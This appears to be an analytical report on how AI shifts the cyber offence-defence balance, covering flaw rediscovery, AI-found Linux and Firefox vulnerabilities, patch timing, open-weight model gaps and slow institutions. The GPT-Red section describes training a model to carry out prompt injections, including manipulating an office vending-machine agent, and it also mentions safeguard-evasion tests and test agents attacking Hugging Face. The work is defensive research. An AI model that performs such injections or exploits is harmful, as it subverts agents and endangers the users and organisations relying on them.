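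A year later, in *Milk or Wine*, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found a more encouraging pattern. They studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, over seven and a half years, and separated old code from new to see whether the original flaws were running out. Reports of flaws in the original code did decline, but half of those flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. At a constant rate, that means finding at most about 2% of them a month. The original code still accounted for 62% of all the flaws reported during the study. The two studies are compatible, since a decline this slow would be hard to see in Rescorla's rougher data.

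A third study, RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), examined flaws that attackers already hold. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group that had collected them. The underlying flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile. If that figure is representative, a defender who fixes a flaw will seldom be fixing one that a particular attacker holds. But Ablon and Bogart could count only rediscoveries that became public, and other groups may have found the same flaws and kept them secret.

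### When both sides use similar models

All three studies describe people searching for flaws with ordinary software tools. AI increases *f*, the share of flaws that defenders find each month, and may also make defenders more likely to find the same flaws as attackers.

Defenders remove more of the flaws an attacker knows about when both sides tend to find the same ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which an attacker knows 50 and defenders fix 200. If the two searches are unrelated, the defenders will remove about 10 of the attacker's 50. If both sides instead use similar models that can find only the same 250 flaws, fixing 200 of those will remove about 40 of the attacker's 50, for the same amount of work. Mozilla similarly argues that a flaw only a skilled person can find favours the attacker, who can spend months looking for just one. Defenders can find it first if machines make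 the search cheap.

OpenAI's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows signs of such overlap. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that one automated run confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of them in public. That is far more than RAND's 5.7%, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because RAND's is a yearly rate for secret exploits and Linux developers do much of their work in the open.

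Overlap helps defenders less if attackers have a better model. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for the 948 Linux flaws, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same set-up. A defender who fixed only what Sol could exploit would have left at least 782 flaws that anyone with GPT-6 Cyber could exploit. So a program that seems nearly free of flaws may still have many that current models can't find.

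The patches also have to reach the kernel. OpenAI sent Linux's developers 304 of the most serious findings with proposed fixes, but it had generated about three times as many patches. A headline claim that the model "found and patched" nearly 1,000 flaws overstates what had happened by then.

Firefox is a useful test of whether the supply of vulnerabilities is shrinking, because Mozilla has searched it heavily. "The defects are finite," Mozilla wrote in April, and its engineers had not seen AI find any flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. Yet Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported another set of vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla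 rated high severity.

Six months of intensive searching did not exhaust the flaws in Firefox. The number remaining may still be falling, but the published counts are not enough to tell. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group many internally discovered flaws in one public entry and now lists them separately. Mozilla also releases new versions more often, so each contains less work, and the models used for searching keep improving. A better test would use the same model to search successive versions of Firefox. It would count flaws in old and new code separately, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD.

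### When AI writes the new code

AI also affects *b*, the number of new flaws developers add each month. If it triples the amount of new code and halves the number of flaws per line, *b* rises by half. In the earlier example, raising *f* from 5% to 20% would bring no benefit if *b* also quadrupled from 20 to 80, because the total would settle at 400 again.

Mozilla acknowledges a version of this risk in a footnote. It believes Firefox's flaws can be found because people designed the browser in parts they could understand. If AI writes programs too complicated for people to follow, their flaws could become more complicated at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla therefore wants important software to remain understandable to humans.

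AI review could offset much of the increase in flaws by catching them before release, when they are easiest to fix. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss its own mistakes. Using a different model or an ordinary testing tool for the review should reduce that risk.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has directly tested whether attack and defence can improve each other, though for attacks on AI models rather than ordinary software. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, a model trained to carry out prompt injections. These are instructions, often hidden in an email, web page or file, that trick an AI agent into doing something its user or developer did not want.

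In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for successful attacks that used only access a real attacker could plausibly have. The defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so refusing to do anything was not a good strategy. As the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, the attacker had to find another.

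In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared this method with training against attackers that did not learn. Defenders that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust. Attackers also seemed to benefit from opponents that learned. Those that trained against an unchanging defender did well against it but worse against unfamiliar defenders.

This is some of the best public evidence that progress on one side can cause progress on the other, but it doesn't prove that the gains compound. The unchanging attackers were ordinary models following instructions, so they may have been worse training partners simply because they were weaker. A stricter test would train new defenders against a fixed copy of the final attacker. If they did as well as defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning, a strong opponent would be enough, even if it didn't improve alongside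 them.

OpenAI then trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. On scenarios from a 2025 contest, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human experts had. After practising in a simulation, it also manipulated an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

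GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, became much harder to trick:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attacks on contest scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| A difficult class of direct attacks | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%; GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |
| Attacks and kinds of task left out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

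GPT-5.6 differed from earlier models in other ways, so GPT-Red may not account for all of the improvement. GPT-Red also helped both train and test the model, which makes the human attacks a more independent check. But their writers had aimed them at older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Even a 4% success rate can be a serious problem if an attacker can keep trying. Real products have protections that the test left out, which should make the true risk lower.

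Wallace and colleagues expect a "flywheel" in which each more robust model trains a stronger attacker, which then helps make the next model more robust. OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and attacks on the contest scenarios succeeded less often with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. This trend fits the idea, but ordinary progress between models could also have produced it.

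The process may not carry over easily to ordinary software. OpenAI controls both the attacker and the defender, and can retrain the defender whenever it finds a weakness. Software makers have to understand each flaw, change the code without breaking anything, and wait for users to install the patch. But a good patch can remove a flaw completely, whereas training a model only makes an attack less likely to work.

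### Removing whole classes of flaw

Defenders can also make some kinds of mistake impossible, or at least useless to an attacker. They then don't have to find each flaw, and the protection also covers future code. In the earlier equation, this lowers *b*. If half of all new flaws belong to one class and defenders eliminate that class, the long-run number of flaws falls by half without extra searching.

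One such change, made by Mozilla, has held up against AI. In recent years several researchers had found ways out of Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that separates websites from the rest of the computer, by altering objects that a more privileged part of the browser relied on. Mozilla locked those objects by default instead of fixing each case separately. When it later read the records of its AI searches, it found many attempts to escape this way, and the change had blocked them all.

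Memory-safe programming languages prevent flaws on a larger scale. In C and C++, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, as happened with Heartbleed. Rust and similar languages prevent most mistakes of this kind automatically. Google began writing more of Android's new code in such languages, and memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The share fell even though Google left most of the old code alone, because flaws are concentrated in new code. Old code gradually gets safer as people find and fix its mistakes, a pattern Ozment and Schechter had observed in OpenBSD.

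AI should make it easier to translate old code into safer languages, but large programs remain difficult to translate. Mozilla helped develop Rust, one such language, and had early access to Mythos Preview, yet it wrote in April 2026 that it could not put all other work on hold to rewrite decades of C++. It also pointed out that Rust prevents only certain classes of flaw. A Rust program can still show private data to the wrong user if its developers set the access rules incorrectly.

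Adding protection to existing code may be a cheaper use of AI. Google DeepMind used CodeMender to add automatic memory checks to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library. Attackers exploited a flaw in libwebp to break into iPhones in 2023, and Google DeepMind says these checks would have made the flaw impossible to exploit.

Machine-checked proofs offer the strongest guarantee. Developers state precisely what a program must do and prove that the code always does it, and another program checks every step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof had around 200,000, or 23 for every line of code. The work took roughly 20 person-years. At that ratio, a program with a million lines of code would need 23 million lines of proof, which is why few developers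 have tried.

Proofs suit AI unusually well because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, however convincing it looks. AI could therefore remove much of the labour that made verifying seL4 so expensive, but there is little public evidence yet of how far the cost has fallen for large, everyday programs. People would still have to decide what to prove, and if they leave out a security requirement, a program could be proved correct and still be insecure.

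## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use AI to patch, harden and rewrite software, but attackers can use it to look for the flaws that remain. The argument's fourth premise is that defensive gains do not cancel offensive ones in time. This could be true even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, because a patch that arrives after a break-in does not undo it.

### What the balance measures

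The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Military scholars developed the idea to explain when one state could conquer another's territory, and security researchers later borrowed it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the balance depends on the goal, the form of conflict and the actors involved. It can therefore be very different for stealing records from a neglected server than for taking over a hardened browser.

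Older definitions use a ratio of spending. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This assumes that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million, which may be false. Garfinkel and Dafoe instead write the attacker's expected success as a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*. For a chosen level of success *S*\*, their main measure is

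*D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*},

the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves that success. A higher value means an easier attack. In the example it is one third. If both budgets grew and the value rose to one half, the growth would have favoured attackers.

Researchers also use the term for other things, such as how much damage attacks do or how efficient they are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is very useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way.

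The different meanings may explain why sources disagree about who starts with the advantage. The Schneier on Security essay says that the balance has long favoured attackers. But AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), talks of helping organisations "retain a defender advantage". Both could be right, because finding some victim is easy but breaking into a particular well-run network is hard.

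### What happens when both sides search harder

AI lets attackers and defenders search far more code for the same money, which is much like raising both sides' budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled attacks that use undiscovered software flaws and found that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit if investment is low and defenders benefit if it is high. At first, extra effort helps attackers find places that defenders have not covered, but once defenders have covered nearly everything, attackers have few gaps left to find.

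Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk round the shorter one. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in the Second World War.

A simplified calculation shows the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers are left with 100*p*(1 − *p*) usable flaws on average.

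| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws left for attackers, on average | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The average number of flaws attackers can use starts to fall once each side finds more than half of them. But if one flaw is enough for a break-in, defenders see almost no benefit until they find about 99%. They benefit at a lower percentage when attackers must combine several flaws, as is usually necessary to take over a computer through Firefox. The share of flaws defenders must find therefore depends on how many barriers an attacker has to cross.

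The calculation leaves out the overlap between similar models' searches, which helps defenders. It also leaves out the new flaws that developers keep adding, and the table assumes that every fix reaches every user at once. These last two simplifications make the defenders' position look better than it is.

The most doubtful assumption is that both sides' efforts grow together. If attackers go from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 90% while defenders remain at 10%, the attackers' average stock rises from 9 to 81. A small open-source project or a local hospital could easily fall behind in this way. Spending on defence can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting software vulnerabilities may help malicious users find and exploit them.

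### The race to patch

After a flaw becomes public, the outcome depends mostly on timing. If an exploit appears *E* days after disclosure and an organisation installs the patch after *P* days, its window of exposure is *P* − *E* days, or zero if the patch comes first. AI can lengthen this window even when it makes defenders faster, as in the invented examples below.

| Situation | Exploit appears | Patch installed | Window |
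|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 days |
| AI helps only attackers | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 days |
| AI helps both sides | Day 1 | Day 15 | 14 days |
| Defenders speed up further | Day 1 | Day 5 | 4 days |
| Zero-day attack | 30 days before disclosure | Day 15 | 45 days |

When AI helps both sides, defenders halve their time but still end up worse off, because they save 15 days while attackers save 19. Defenders would have to install the patch by day 11 to get back to a ten-day window.

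The later rows are more encouraging for defenders. An attacker who already has an exploit on day 1 can save at most one more day after disclosure, whereas every day that defenders save shortens the window by a day. The exception is a zero-day attack, which starts before defenders know about the flaw. Installing patches faster still helps there, but only finding the flaw earlier can remove the first 30 days.

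Organisations don't all patch on the same day, so it also matters how many are still vulnerable when the exploit appears. If half of the unpatched systems install the patch every ten days, a quarter are still vulnerable to an exploit that appears on day 20. If AI halves that interval to five days but the exploit appears on day 1, 87% are vulnerable when attacks begin.

The first part of this example, much faster exploits, is close to what researchers have measured. In a RAND study of a private stockpile of zero-days, Ablon and Bogart found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites this figure as a sign of how much skill the work required. In the 2026 ExploitGym tests, Claude Mythos Preview produced an exploit within two hours for about one vulnerability in six, although the usual software protections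 were off.

Attackers in the real world have sped up too. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* put the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation at days, and judged that AI would "almost certainly" reduce it further. Attackers were already exploiting simple flaws this quickly in 2014, when they were using Heartbleed within 24 hours of its disclosure. AI's main effect may be to make difficult flaws as quick to exploit as simple ones.

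AI may not speed up installation as much. It can write a patch quickly, but an organisation may still want to test the patch, wait for a quiet period and restart the affected machines. If writing the patch takes 5 of the 30 days and everything else takes 25, an exploit that appears on day 1 still leaves a window of 24 days even if the patch is written instantly. AI could also help with testing, but someone has to trust the result enough to change a system that other people depend on. Heartbleed's patch was available from the first day, yet some sites still lacked it almost two months later.

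### Whether the danger is temporary

A hopeful view is that defenders will win in the long run, after a dangerous transition. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives this view some support, because growth in effort helps attackers at first and defenders later. Mozilla's belief that defenders can win "decisively" also depends on defenders eventually finding nearly every flaw.

Schneier, Adkins and Evron describe how defence might develop, in four overlapping phases:

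1. AI makes vulnerability researchers more productive and lets less skilled people do some of their work. Something similar happened when software tools made it easier to take apart unfamiliar programs.
2. Companies turn the researchers' methods into products that run continuously and at scale. The essay calls this "VulnOps".
3. Finding and fixing flaws becomes a routine stage of software development, so that many flaws never reach users.
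4. Organisations find and patch flaws in the software they already run, including software that other companies made.

By late 2026, parts of the first three phases were visible. Patch the Planet gives small projects expertise they lacked, OSS Scanner offers AI searches as a service, and Mozilla planned to have agents check every change to Firefox. The fourth phase would shorten the window of exposure most, because nobody would have to wait for the software's maker. It would also be the hardest to reach, because of the correctness and liability problems the essay raises.

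The three writers call all of this speculation, give no dates and do not predict that defenders will end up with the advantage. Governments have been firmer about the near future. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) describes a rare joint statement in June 2026 by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), which warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. The warning is evidence that officials expect a dangerous period, but it is little evidence of how that period will end.

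There may also be more than one transition. If each new model can exploit flaws that its predecessor could not, as GPT-6 Cyber did with the Linux kernel, defenders will have to catch up repeatedly. The danger would then last at least until new models stopped finding many new flaws.

### Organisations that fall behind

The balance could move towards defenders for some organisations and towards attackers for others. The NCSC sees only a "remote chance" that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore expects a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that become more vulnerable. In a press release, the NCSC describes the divide as one between organisations and warns that those that fall behind will raise the overall threat to the country.

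The average time that organisations are exposed to an exploit can fall even as the slowest to patch become more exposed. Suppose nine organisations in ten cut their patching time from 30 days to 5, the tenth always takes 200, and exploits appear on day 1 instead of day 20. The average gap between exploit and patch falls from 27 days to 23.5, while the tenth organisation's gap grows from 180 days to 199.

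| | Window for the fast nine | Window for the slow one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 days | 180 days | 27 days |
| After AI | 4 days | 199 days | 23.5 days |

The average window gets shorter, so defence has gained by that measure, but the slow organisation is worse off and now accounts for about 85% of all the exposure.

Patching quickly only partly protects an organisation, because organisations depend on one another. The ShinyHunters theft from a software provider showed that one break-in can expose many customers. A company that patches within a day can still lose its data if a supplier takes months.

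Some systems rarely or never get patches. The maker may have stopped supporting a product or gone out of business, or a factory may be unable to stop a machine to update the computer that controls it. The NCSC singles out industrial technology of this kind, where its security is weaker, as likely to face a greater threat. For unpatched systems, *P* has no upper limit, so a faster exploit starts the exposure sooner. Owners can still protect these systems by disconnecting them from the internet or restricting what can reach them.

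In 2026 the NCSC judged that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The NCSC's chief executive said that many significant incidents were still possible because "the fundamentals are not in place". In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

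One of the NCSC's forecasts was too cautious about what AI could do. In May 2025 it thought that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. But nobody was directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They were OpenAI's test agents with reduced safeguards, so the forecast may still be roughly right about ordinary criminals.

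### Giving defenders the best models first

Developers can try to favour defence by controlling who gets a strong model and when. Mozilla, for example, got early access to Mythos Preview. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's most advanced security functions to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

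For everyone else, safeguards are supposed to make the model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reports that in tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is a concern if an attacker can keep trying, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and has other layers of protection. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including defence, more at launch than it intended in the long run.

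Vetting also leaves many defenders out. A company has to know that a programme exists, qualify for it and employ someone who can act on the findings. A commentary from RUSI argues that access to such tools will become part of the minimum standard for defence, since human experts can't simply substitute for them. It also raises a longer-term concern about how the UK can use the best tools without depending on the firms that make them.

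Restrictions on a model work only while attackers can't get an equally good one elsewhere. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't withdraw them, watch how people use them or ban anyone. The defenders' head start therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models are behind restricted ones.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap between open and closed models by comparing a new open model's release date with that of an older closed model that performs about as well. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by mid-2026.

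The newer estimate comes mainly from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also says its tests probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it did not tune the set-up to get their best performance.

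Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a later model. On Epoch AI's index of security benchmarks, GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, so the gap had not obviously continued to narrow.

Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model from China. For the price of one run with Claude, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Extra runs help only on tasks that the cheaper model can sometimes do, and DeepSeek's model did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. Safeguards did little to hinder AISI's tests of either open model.

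In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before its parameters were due to become public. CAISI (2026) gives these preliminary results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
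| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, exploits that could run any code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The 76% comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

How far behind Kimi K3 is depends on the measure. It completed all of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so. By that measure, the gap is about three months. But Mythos Preview succeeded three times and averaged 22 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17, closer to Claude Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a gap of about five months. Kimi K3 was further behind on building complete exploits, since it produced none.

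The one success is the more worrying result for defenders of small, badly protected networks. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack such networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a foothold. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test range had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through, so the result is much weaker evidence about the risk to well-protected organisations.

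Open-weight developers can choose to keep their models further behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed security-related material from the general training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, that would still allow it to release an open model just behind the best closed one. Leaving the material out may also delay hacking ability by only a few months, as seems to have happened with Claude Opus 5.

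### Whether a few months is enough

Open models are fewer months behind the leading models than they were in 2025, but by a rough calculation the gap in ability has not narrowed. In 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months, and AISI estimated that the time horizons of leading models doubled every 8 months. Leading models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. The lag has since fallen to 4 to 7 months, but AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time was also shorter, at 4.7 months, which gives a ratio of about 1.8 to 2.8.

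A defender who uses AI to search for flaws more effectively than an attacker, or to detect one, benefits from having the more capable AI, but that benefit may not last. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that when performance approaches a ceiling, the leader has little or no advantage left, and the outcome depends on whether the ability itself favours attack or defence. For example, if both sides' models can find every flaw in a program, the defender gains nothing from having the better one.

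For patching, calendar time matters more, and a few months can be enough for an organisation that moves fast. Mozilla fixed hundreds of Firefox flaws in April 2026 alone. But a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, as Mozilla's experience with GLM 5.3 suggests, so an attacker may not need a model that could find the flaw unaided.

Suppose defenders with a new model take two months to find and fix a program's flaws. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have an equally good model or, in the last row of the table, as soon as a patch reveals it. One customer installs patches after a month and another after a year.

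| | Exposure of the fast customer | Exposure of the slow customer |
|---|---|---|
| No head start | 3 months | 14 months |
| Six-month head start, patches reveal nothing | None | 8 months |
| Six-month head start, patches reveal the flaws | 1 month | 12 months |

If patches reveal nothing about the flaws they fix, the head start protects the fast customer completely and spares the slow one six months of exposure. If patches reveal the flaws, it spares each customer only the two months that defenders spent finding and fixing them. Extending the lead from six months to a year would not change the last row, because attackers can learn the flaws from the patches without catching up. For flaws like these, installing patches automatically would help the slow customer far more than keeping the best models from attackers for longer.

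## Why institutions may respond too slowly

A head start helps defenders only if people act on it in time. Someone has to decide when to publish a flaw, someone has to catalogue it, and thousands of organisations have to install the patch. The argument's fifth premise is that institutions do all this more slowly than AI capability grows. The table compares recent gains in capability with the time various responses take.

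| Process | Time | What causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI time horizons double (AISI, February 2026) | 4.7 months | – |
| OpenAI goes from its first "High" cyber model to its first "Critical" one | 7 months | – |
| The best models go from beating a weakly defended range to beating a hardened one | 7 months | – |
| Open-weight models catch up with leading ones | 4–7 months | – |
| OpenAI settles whether a model is "Critical" | 25 days | Testing |
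| Organisations fully fix a flaw that attackers are exploiting | 43 days (median, 2025) | Staff, testing and restarts |
| A software maker fixes a flaw before the finder publishes it | Up to 90 days, by custom | Writing and testing the patch |
| AISI builds a hard cyber range | 5 months | Specialist labour |
| US agencies prepare for a three-day patching deadline | 180 days | Staff and new procedures |
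| New York's AI safety law goes from bill to force | 21 months | Political decisions |
| The US vulnerability database clears its backlog | Unfinished since early 2024 | Staff |
| US Cyber Command gets dedicated money for AI | Years | Budget decisions |
| The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes from proposal to full effect | 63 months | Political decisions and product redesign |

At AISI's rate, time horizons grow by about 13% in 25 days, 2.1-fold in five months and 22-fold in 21 months. The last figure assumes that the trend continues for nearly two years, which is uncertain.

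Delay does more harm when a response depends on a judgement about what current AI can do, such as how hard to make a test or which model to restrict, because that judgement may be out of date by the time the response takes effect. A rule that organisations must disconnect unsupported machines is useful against both weak and strong models, so it can still help if it comes late.

### The vulnerability databases

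Most security teams learn of new flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, where its analysts add details such as which products each flaw affects. Teams use these details to decide what to patch first.

NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, doubling about every 2.7 years. AI's time horizons have grown faster than that, but NIST already could not keep up with the submissions. Its analysts added details to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry. It now prioritises flaws that could do widespread damage, and it moved most of the old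 backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist: "our ability to keep up is just not there".

Submissions then sped up. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, had forecast 66,000 CVEs for 2026. *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (DefectDojo, 2026) reports that the count passed that number in September, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Even if the count reached 66,000 on 1 September, the daily rate since then has been at least 1.6 times the average for the earlier months. If NIST raised its output by another 45%, it would analyse about 61,000 entries a year, well short of the 2026 total.

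The count is a poor measure of danger. Much of the rise probably reflects defenders finding and fixing more flaws, and some reflects changes in how flaws are counted, such as Mozilla's decision to list its own discoveries separately. NIST has also always prioritised flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The gap matters more for a serious flaw that nobody has exploited yet, because AI shortens the time before someone does.

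Plans to repair the system have moved slowly. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Comments were due by 13 October (todb, 2026, *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*), so NIST was still collecting ideas six months after admitting it could not keep up. One reply proposes four structural changes to the whole CVE system (Institute for Security and Technology, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*). In September the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its own framework for better CVE data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

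The CVE programme's funding is another weak point, and this problem came from slow decisions rather than the shortage of analysts that explains the backlog. In April 2025 the government contract that pays for the programme came within hours of lapsing. More than a year later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that an amendment to write CISA's responsibility for the programme into law was still only planned.

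### Deadlines for patches

Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, adopted a widely copied policy in 2021. A maker gets 90 days to release a patch, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If the patch comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users can install the patch.

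Ninety days of secrecy is fairly safe if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. RAND estimated that someone else would find and disclose 5.7% of the zero-days in its stockpile each year, which implies a chance of about 1.4% for a given flaw within 90 days. The chance is probably much higher when many people search with similar models. A new model can also arrive before the 90 days end, as Astra did after GPT-5.6 Sol, and exploit flaws that its predecessor could not.

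Governments have shortened the next stage, in which organisations install the patch. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced two older sets of rules with a directive that makes US federal agencies fix the most dangerous flaws first and lets them postpone the rest. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists the four criteria:

- The affected system is exposed to the public internet.
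- An attacker could automate the whole exploit.
- The exploit could give the attacker control of the system.
- Someone is already using it in real attacks.

If a flaw meets all four, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. The deadline assumes that a patch or some other remedy exists.

Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, set the same date for suppliers to adopt matching rules. So even an urgent order to patch within three days took half a year to come fully into effect.

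Most organisations are already far behind on fixing known flaws. According to Verizon's annual study of data breaches, cited by CyberScoop, in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. That median presumably covers only the flaws they did fix, so it understates how long the typical flaw on the list stays open.

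The directive's best feature is that it saves work as well as demanding it. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that, and he doubts that over a hundred agencies can meet them today. AI may make these deadlines more common, because better models will be able to automate more exploits. If the urgent share rose from 1% to 5%, the same agency would have 50 emergencies per 1,000 flaws instead of 10.

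### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluators have to build a hard test before the model that requires it exists. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and that both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

The range was still useful, because it showed a large difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it can no longer show how much better the next model is at reaching the same goal, except by time and cost. AISI tested Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI launched it, so the result could in principle have affected the release. The public learned of the result only on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

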